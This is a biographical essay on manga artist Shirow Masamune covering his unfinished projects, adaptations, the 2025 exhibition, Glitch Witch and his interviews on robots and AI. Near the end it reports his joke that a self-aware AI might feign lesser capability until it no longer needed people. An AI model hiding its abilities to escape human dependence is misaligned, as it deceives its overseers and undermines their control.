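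*Neuro Hard*, a mixture of comic, prose and reference notes about a planet of giant wasps, ran in the magazine *Comic Dragon* from August 1992. According to the anime site Zimmerit, Shirow expected it to take about 80 pages but completed 48. He did finish *Dominion Conflict One* (1992–1993), which restarted the tank police series, but Herpich notes that its back page lists three further volumes, none of which appeared.

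Fans usually blame the earthquake that struck Kobe in January 1995 for Shirow's abandoned projects. Schodt reports that it destroyed his house, and Katsurada told Tommy that Shirow had been saying since 2001 that it had damaged most of his manuscripts and that the rest would be hard to find in the warehouse. Herpich writes that Shirow himself blamed the abandoned projects on the loss of his notes and reference material. This is less certain than the damage, because Zimmerit attributes the claim about *Neuro Hard* to Toren Smith of Studio Proteus and could not find the original statement.

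The loss of Shirow's notes in the earthquake can't be why he stopped the older stories, though it may well have kept him from returning to them. The last chapter of *Neuro Hard* was in the June 1994 issue, more than six months before the earthquake, and *Appleseed* had stopped well before that. Shirow also went on drawing comics after the earthquake, including the whole magazine run of *Man-Machine Interface*. Some of the material survived. In 2017 Seishinsha published a book of rough *Appleseed* drawings that had been found by accident, and pages from the fifth *Appleseed* turned up for an exhibition in 2025.

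More likely, he had taken on too much for one person without assistants. In 1992 he was working on *Conflict One*, *Neuro Hard*, a *Ghost in the Shell* story, a set of wordless shorts called *Exon Depot* and possibly *Appleseed*. He told Dark Horse that his working hours and efficiency fluctuated, and that fitting his schedule to deadlines was "a real struggle". He also changed his pages so heavily for the book editions that Katsurada joked about what the point of serialising them had been. *Comic Dragon* went from quarterly to monthly at the end of 1993, and a fan site that Zimmerit cites suggests that this ended *Neuro Hard*, which is plausible but only a guess.

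The first four volumes of *Appleseed* had come out directly as books, and an old fan page quotes Shirow as saying that serialisation still did not suit the series. He held up a collected English edition of the new chapters because he was unhappy with them and wanted to fix them first. When Animerica asked in 2005 whether he would continue the story, he said there were "decidedly no plans or even intentions" to do so.

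SF Encyclopedia adds that he looked after his ageing father for more than a decade, and presumes that he had enough money to take only the projects he enjoyed. Zimmerit also suspects that he wanted easier work without manga deadlines. Both are reasonable inferences.

In 2023 Shirow told Young Magazine that he did not want to leave some of his old ideas unfinished and had been thinking about how to preserve them. He had stories in mind about a 3D printer that places individual molecules with grids of light, and about another world where magic circles work in a similar way, but was not sure when he would get to them.

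### Erotic illustration

Erotic illustration became a large part of Shirow's published work from the early 2000s. Kodansha's *Young Magazine Uppers* carried it from 2002 until the magazine closed in 2004, and Kodansha issued six poster books under the name *Galgrease* in 2003 and 2004. Seishinsha followed with eight volumes in its *Pieces* series between 2010 and 2012, and published only one volume of *Intron Depot* in that period. Since 2010 his main outlet for this work has been the publisher GOT. GOT's series *W・Tails Cat* began in 2012 and reached a fifth volume in 2026.

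In his preface to the fourth *W・Tails Cat* (2025), Shirow states that his mainstream and erotic works share one continuity and gives a reading order. The series is set in 2217, and its fourth volume introduces Ronne, the being that resulted from Kusanagi's merger with the Puppet Master. Part of Kusanagi's later story therefore now appears only in books for adults.

The publication dates suggest that the change was slower than Herpich describes. Five years passed between the magazine run of *Man-Machine Interface* and the first of the posters in *Uppers*, and Shirow spent much of that time designing for games and animation and illustrating novels. Herpich says the change happened "almost overnight" and finds it close to inexplicable.

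### Designs and outlines for other people

Some of this work did not help his reputation. For the animated *Landlock* (1995 or 1996, depending on the source), he drew two package illustrations and a creature that the production never used. For *Gundress* (1999), he designed the setting, the characters and their armoured suits. The film opened in Japanese cinemas with whole scenes unfinished, and the audience received apology letters promising a videotape of the completed version. SF Encyclopedia suggests that his involvement in such projects often amounted to a few hours' work or handing over existing sketches. That may be true of *Landlock*, but his designs for *Gundress* were detailed, and he was dismayed when the film replaced his intended heroine with another member of her team.

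Shirow was more involved in *Ghost in the Shell: Stand Alone Complex*, a television series that Kenji Kamiyama directed for Production I.G from 2002. He provided plots for several episodes of the first season and approved the scripts before production. He also sketched characters and machines, including the Tachikomas, which replace the manga's Fuchikomas. Oshii took over as adviser for the second season. Shirow then helped Production I.G devise two original series, *Ghost Hound* (2007) and *Real Drive* (2008).

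Shirow supplied an outline for *Ghost in the Shell: Arise* (2013), an alternative account of Kusanagi's early career, and told the staff to do what they wanted with it. They used less of his story than the first season of *Stand Alone Complex* had, but followed his character and machine designs more closely.

Shirow seems content with this arrangement. He told Young Magazine in 2023 that each director brings different themes and a different sense of beauty, and that the animated versions respond to his manga rather than retrace it. He told Animerica that the 2004 computer-animated film *Appleseed* was a rare case in which he felt happy all the way through, and he credited the director.

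For *Pandora in the Crimson Shell: Ghost Urn*, Shirow gave another manga author, Kōshi Rikudō, a story from the middle of his own fictional history. Rikudō wrote the manga and shared the drawing with Rin Hitotose, while Shirow supplied the original story, the designs and notes for every volume. Kadokawa published it in 26 volumes from 2012 to 2024. It connects the worlds of *Appleseed* and *Ghost in the Shell*. According to Shirow, it also covers the first half of the Puppet Master's story, up to the point where the program begins to want to merge with Kusanagi. While he was preparing material for both *Pandora* and *Arise*, names and ideas got mixed up between them, and one officer, Lieutenant Colonel Kurtz, moved from one project to the other.

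In 2026 the studio Science SARU went back to the first volume of the manga. Its series *The Ghost in the Shell* ran for ten episodes from 7 July to 8 September and restored the comic side of Kusanagi that Oshii had removed. The idea seems to have come from the production rather than from Shirow. In *'The Ghost in the Shell' Director, Character Designer on Keeping Motoko True*, Colbert (2026) asked the director, Mokochan, why the studio had dropped Oshii's austere tone. Mokochan replied that they had not set out to change it, and that the tone came from the decision to base the series on the manga.

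The character designer, Shuhei Handa, gave much the same reason for keeping the jokes. Both preferred drawing by hand to using AI because they saw the human body and the mystery of people as central to the manga. The producers did depart from the manga by changing Kusanagi's holiday scene to suit the age rating.

On 23 October 2026, the official website of the TV anime *攻殻機動隊 THE GHOST IN THE SHELL* announced in a notice titled *「攻殻機動隊」新作アニメーション制作始動！* that Science SARU had started work on another *Ghost in the Shell* animation. The notice credits Shirow with the original manga and gives no release date.

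### The 2025 exhibition

Shirow's first large exhibition ran at the Setagaya Literary Museum in Tokyo from 12 April to 17 August 2025. It began with conversations between Katsurada and the retailer Parco, which had worked with Kodansha on an *Akira* project. They chose 2025 because it was forty years since *Appleseed* and thirty since Oshii's film. Katsurada told Tommy that he wanted people who knew the film to learn how good its original author was.

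Katsurada asked Shirow for every original page he could find. The Setagaya Literary Museum showed about 440 items, including some 300 manga pages, his drawing tools and books from his collection. Pen's *Shirow Masamune and the Legacy of ‘Ghost in the Shell’* (2025) says the pages show his move from analogue to digital work. Shirow did not appear, but he wrote wall commentaries, which visitors enjoyed, according to the museum's annual report, *2025年度 年報*.

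The Shirow exhibition at the Setagaya Literary Museum had drawn more than 45,000 visitors by 7 August. The annual report gives a final figure of 57,155 over 110 days, so roughly a fifth came in the last ten days. The museum's other special exhibition that year, on the scholar of Japanese literature Donald Keene, drew 8,996 in 93 days. The Shirow exhibition then ran in Osaka from 5 September to 5 October, without some of the original drawings.

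The exhibition shop had more than thirty T-shirt designs. Katsurada said these were the first official goods based on the manga itself, because he had not wanted to get in the way of the animated versions. Until then, all such goods on sale had been bootlegs.

### *Glitch Witch*

Shirow said in 2023 that *Glitch Witch* would tell the second half of the Puppet Master's story, which *Pandora* had left untold. Work on a video version had progressed in 2008 and 2020, but the project had gone dormant again. It appeared as a manga on 9 September 2026, the day after the Science SARU series ended. Kodansha's website Yanmaga Web publishes it every other Wednesday, with art by Naoki Azuma, a professional manga artist since 1998. Ghost in the Shell Official Global Site's *GLITCH WITCH* (2026) describes Shirow as the writer and character designer but credits him under "Original Concept", so it is unclear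 how much of the finished script is his.

The story begins on 10 April 2029, while Kusanagi and Aramaki are still preparing to set up Section 9. The FBI, the military and a group of AI researchers investigate a series of incidents across the United States. They find the Puppet Master, under its original name of Project 2501, fighting another AI that controls the fate of humanity.

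## Interviews and stated views on technology and AI, 1993–2026

Shirow's absence from his own exhibition was typical of him. He does not let anyone photograph him and rarely meets interviewers, and he answered Nikkei Asia's questions by email in 2025. SF Encyclopedia calls him "publicity-shy".

Even Schodt, one of Shirow's translators, needed nearly a year to arrange an interview with him, which took place on 28 January 1998. The interview was for the American technology magazine *Wired*, but the magazine's staff and editorial direction had changed by the time the article was ready, and a shortened version went to *Manga Max*. Schodt could not photograph Shirow or see where he worked. As Schodt explains in *An Ambient Masamune Shirow Space*, he instead toured Kobe with Shirow's friend and editor Shigehiko Ogasawara, photographing places that might have influenced the drawings. Shirow then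 met him in a hotel lobby. Schodt found him comfortable to be around but somewhat shy, with a soft voice and a trace of the local dialect.

Shirow did not explain the ban on photographs to Schodt or Nikkei Asia, but he has said more about why he does not seek attention. He told Nikkei Asia that it would become painful for him if he started to put recognition or popularity first. In 1998, Schodt asked him whether it was good that manga authors had become celebrities whose views people sought on everything from art to politics. Shirow replied that audiences should check that an opinion comes from an expert and rests on solid data. He said cartoonists were "ultimately just cartoonists" and that he felt uneasy about pontificating on the state of the world, though he thought it was probably all right as long as he made clear that the opinion was only his own. His views on AI are likewise best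 read as those of a well-read layman.

Shirow is also careful when discussing adaptations of his work. He told Nikkei Asia that he does not object when films depart from his style or themes, but that "certain depictions and judgments" had left him with some thoughts, though he gave no examples.

Shirow uses less technology than readers of his books might expect. In 1998 he worked a great deal with computers and carried a small mobile phone, but he did not use the internet, which surprised Schodt. As of 2025 he had no smartphone or social media accounts.

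He may have given part of the reason in 1998, though he was talking about Japan in general. He thought the telephone suited Japanese habits better than the internet because people there listen for nuance, and a voice or even the hour of a call can show what someone really wants. He expected people to start posing for the camera once pictures were involved, making it harder to tell their real intentions from the ones they show in public, so he may have seen little reason to join a social network.

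### Three decades of interviews

Trish Ledoux interviewed Shirow in 1993, and Toren Smith of Studio Proteus interviewed him in 1994. The long Dark Horse interview followed in 1995. That year he also talked with Oshii for the weekly *Young Magazine* before the film opened. According to the magazine, they discussed the film and avoided the manga. Schodt's interview came in 1998 and Animerica's in 2005. At some point Shirow also answered questions about drawing technique for the French publisher Glénat. *Young Magazine* published a three-part interview with him in October 2023, and in 2025 he gave interviews to Nikkei Asia and the Japanese newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun*.

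Young Magazine presented the 2023 conversation as Shirow's first in-depth interview about the manga *Ghost in the Shell*. The official announcement on theghostintheshell.jp, *First Long Interview Featuring Original Author Shirow Masamune*, describes it as one of the first times he had discussed the work in an interview. That wording is safer because Schodt had already asked him about the book's networks and robots, though no interviewer before 2023 had gone through how he made it.

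Most of these interviews are about drawing, publishing and his characters. He discusses technology mainly in his interviews with Schodt and Nikkei Asia, which are 27 years apart.

### Robots, law and money in 1998

Schodt asked whether robots and cyborgs would one day live in Japan as full members of society. Shirow said it would be great fun but that he did not expect it in his lifetime. He also wondered whether a robot advanced enough to live with people on equal terms would still be a robot, or "just a human made of different materials".

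He laughed as he said it, but the remark fits his fiction, in which Kusanagi counts as a person because of her ghost, whatever the rest of her is made of. He did not say, however, what the robot would have to be equal in, which matters because a machine could match people at work or in conversation and still feel nothing.

He came closest to an answer when he talked about emotions. He said that building a humanoid robot means finding out how much of a human being one can reproduce, and that the robots of the time showed only that engineers understood muscles and bones. Some people had begun to explain emotions as chemistry. Shirow asked what that would make us, and thought our feeling that there must be something more might point to other factors. The feeling is weak evidence, because chemistry could produce it too, but he claimed only that it left room for research. He expected robots to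 come much closer to humans once someone added chemical reactions, perhaps through a new biological computer, although his own character the Puppet Master has no chemistry.

Schodt also told him about the Mukta Institute, where the roboticist Masahiro Mori and other scientists used Buddhism to encourage creativity in research. Mori believed that developing robots could help people understand themselves better and even reach the mind of a Buddha. Shirow had not heard of the institute and found it interesting, but he saw a problem. He jokingly asked how many people would be able to follow a robot that understood Buddha-nature and tried to explain it to them. The joke extends his point that most people treat computers like magic, because a machine wiser than its users would be even harder for them to check.

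Shirow's more immediate worries were legal. Factory robots that could not think already worked alongside people, and he supposed that robot vacuum cleaners would seem a lot more human. He expected the real trouble to start with true humanoids, and imagined one tripping and injuring a child, which would lead to lawsuits.

He gave a similar answer when Schodt asked whether Japan would easily absorb the technologies in his manga, such as genetic engineering and micromachines. He thought the average person would accept them very quickly, partly because people in Japan want to have what everyone else has, but that the law would take ages. His example was organ transplants, which the country had argued about endlessly and had only just begun to allow.

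The example doesn't quite support him. Schodt understood that heart transplants in Japan had stopped because of an early failure, and Shirow said that if anything goes wrong while a technology is being introduced, everything stops. Ogasawara, who sat in on the interview, pointed out that phones and computers had spread easily because they had not really hurt anyone. Shirow agreed, and added that matters get much more complicated when a technology acts directly on the body, as injected micromachines would. *Ghost in the Shell* is full of such technology. The public might well hesitate over it as long as legislators do, in which case slow laws would partly result from public doubt.

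Shirow saw little chance of an anti-technology movement in Japan. He thought people there worried more about schools, the legal system and welfare, and that technology became a problem only through the way people used it. But he thought something had to be done about the growing gap between rich and poor if technology was to be useful to everyone. He suggested a "compassionate capitalism" with more social guarantees, somewhere between the existing system and socialism, and said he would like experts to work on it.

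He also thought that virtual worlds could not replace travel, though he had never been abroad and was afraid of flying. He argued that someone has to program a virtual world, so nothing in it is totally unpredictable, whereas people make unexpected discoveries in the real world. But the Game of Life, which he admired, is fully programmed and still surprises its players. He argued more convincingly that people would have to understand the natural world completely before they could copy it perfectly, and that they were still burning down its forests.

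### When the technology caught up

By 2023, some of the technology Shirow had drawn in the 1980s existed. When Young Magazine suggested that reality would eventually overtake his fictional universe, he agreed that several technologies had already done so. He took no credit for predicting them. He said that technicians had worked hard to change the world in the way they wanted, and that he had read about their science and thought it would be good in a story. He was then following quantum computer research at the Institute for Molecular Science in Okazaki, and he referred readers to the June 2023 issue of *Nikkei Science*.

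Nippon.com's *Shirow Masamune and the Predictions of “Ghost in the Shell”* (2025) writes of his "prophetic power" but likewise traces it to the science magazines he had read since he was a boy. That seems right, because researchers often write about what they hope to build, and an author who reads them for decades will predict some things correctly without special foresight.

Shirow was also not worried that science fiction might run out of material as its ideas became real. He told Nikkei Asia that some of Jules Verne's inventions had come true, often in a more refined form than Verne imagined, and that the genre had survived.

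### AI as one more tool

Nikkei Asia published its email interview with Shirow during the Tokyo run of the 2025 exhibition. The influences on display included *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter's book on the foundations of thought, which is well known among AI researchers.

Shirow accepted that AI raises many concerns, but he also thought that humanity has problems that would be hard to solve without it, though he did not name any. He thought people were already on an "irreversible path" and had to act and adapt even if they were not yet fully capable of doing so. He said that, viewed broadly, adopting AI was another step in a long history of new technologies that includes the railway and the telephone.

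He said the same of his own story. *Ghost in the Shell* was "no different from the present day" in how people use AI and similar technology. He called Kusanagi's merger with the Puppet Master an "advanced functional enhancement" and compared it to people using smartphones all the time. His remarks add up to an argument:

1. People build tools that extend what they can do. Railways and aeroplanes take them further, and telecommunications let them talk to someone on the other side of the world.
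2. These tools have not made them any less human.
3. A smartphone that someone uses all day enhances that person's abilities in the same way.
4. Merging with an AI, as Kusanagi does, is a more advanced enhancement of the same kind.
5. So a person who merges with an AI is still human.

Shirow's comparison implies that someone who merges with the Puppet Master is still human, though he did not say so quite as flatly. Few people would deny that passengers are still human when they get off a train, and it isn't much harder to accept this of smartphone users. The argument depends on whether merging with the Puppet Master is really like using a phone.

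In the manga, Kusanagi's merger with the Puppet Master is mostly unlike enhancing oneself with a phone. The Puppet Master wants offspring of its own and will not guarantee that Kusanagi will still be herself afterward. She also cannot undo the merger, and one could as easily say that the Puppet Master has enhanced itself with her.

Shirow's remark about robots makes the comparison even harder. If a machine equal to people is a human made of different materials, then the Puppet Master, which argues its own case, has a fair claim to be human. Kusanagi has then joined with another person rather than picked up a tool, and the history of railways is of very little help in understanding that.

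Shirow can be defended in two ways. Nikkei Asia's examples of present-day AI include the social media algorithms that choose what people see, which already serve the aims of the companies that run them as well as those of the user. A device that steers its owner towards aims of its own is therefore less exotic than it was in 1989, although the algorithms' aims still belong to the companies. The other defence is that he was asking whether the result is human, not whether it is still Kusanagi. The new being could be human without being her, much as a child is human without being either of its parents. The Puppet Master's refusal to give a guarantee would then be a serious warning to her, but it would not count against Shirow.

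Even so, he once considered a title for the sequel that referred to a new kind of being, which suggests a larger change than acquiring a better phone.

He came closest to conceding the difficulty when he discussed human ancestry. Speaking to Nikkei Asia, he supposed that "human" covers every species in our line back to *Ardipithecus*, which lived around six million years ago. He left open whether people would still count as human if they changed as much again.

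*Ardipithecus* was a small, partly tree-dwelling creature with a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's. Modern people are very different from such creatures, yet no generation in the line between them would have noticed that it was turning into something else. Enhancement could work the same way. People may still be human after the step from a telephone to a smartphone, and after the step from a smartphone to an implant, but this does not show that they will be human after a hundred more such steps.

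A definition of "human" broad enough to include *Ardipithecus* would probably also include Kusanagi after the merger. But someone who fears that AI will change people beyond recognition will take little comfort in hearing that their descendants will be human in the sense that *Ardipithecus* was.

Shirow said that whether enhancement is good depends on what individuals decide and do, and that even with advanced technology people live within a narrow range of perception, shaped largely by mistakes and delusions. That may be the most convincing part of his case for continuity. People with better tools still misjudge the world, and he evidently did not expect AI to change this.

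### Doubts about AGI

In mid-2025, Nikkei Asia also asked Shirow about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. He was cautiously sceptical. He thought the AI of that time still had major hurdles to clear before society could adopt it widely, including recognising its own errors, and that it needed a regulatory framework. His concern about regulation goes back to 1998, when he complained that the law was slow.

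If someone did build human-like AI, Shirow thought the greatest risk concerned "whether fundamental universal values can be upheld fairly and justly" once society relied on computers for its decisions. He expected religious, political and other interests to try to influence how the AI was made. He wondered how an AGI would answer when asked whether abortion is ethically legitimate, or whether a particular territorial claim is valid. He argued that its answers would inevitably reflect its developers' values, which come from their companies, cultures and countries.

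These examples are well chosen because it is hard to see what a neutral answer would be. An AI could decline to take sides, or set out the main positions and let the user choose, but its developers would still have to decide which questions to treat this way. For example, a government that regards an island as plainly its own will not like to see the matter described as a dispute.

"Inevitably" is probably too strong, though. Developers can fail to give a system the values they intended, as the makers of the Puppet Master did. Shirow partly allowed for this when he predicted that AGI would develop "regardless of rationality, preferences, professional ethics, or the intentions of its engineers". That prediction is in tension with the claim that its answers will carry its developers' values, unless he meant that individual engineers have little influence and the companies and states behind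 them have a great deal.

In *Black Magic* and *Appleseed*, Shirow had already worried about who could restrain a computer that governs. In his comments to Nikkei Asia, he turned to the earlier question of who built the computer and what they wanted from it.

"What's more frightening than AI is human beings themselves," Shirow said, much as he had told Schodt that technology is only a problem in the way people use it. But he also joked that a self-aware AI might pretend to be less capable than it was until it no longer needed people. In that scenario, the danger would come from the machine's own aims, as it could with the Puppet Master, rather than from how people used it.

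### The *Nikkei Science* issue

In July 2026 *Nikkei Science*, the Japanese edition of *Scientific American*, published a special issue that Shirow had edited, *The Science of SF: How to Create Masamune Shirow*. He chose 27 articles from the magazine that had inspired or particularly interested him, and added new artwork and a long afterword. The main subjects are evolution, AI, quantum mechanics and religious philosophy.

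The format suited Shirow, who doubted that cartoonists should pronounce on the world. Most of the issue consists of articles from a science magazine, and his opinions show mainly in what he picked. His choice of subjects also resembles his conversation with Nikkei Asia a year earlier, when he went from a question about AI to six million years of human evolution.
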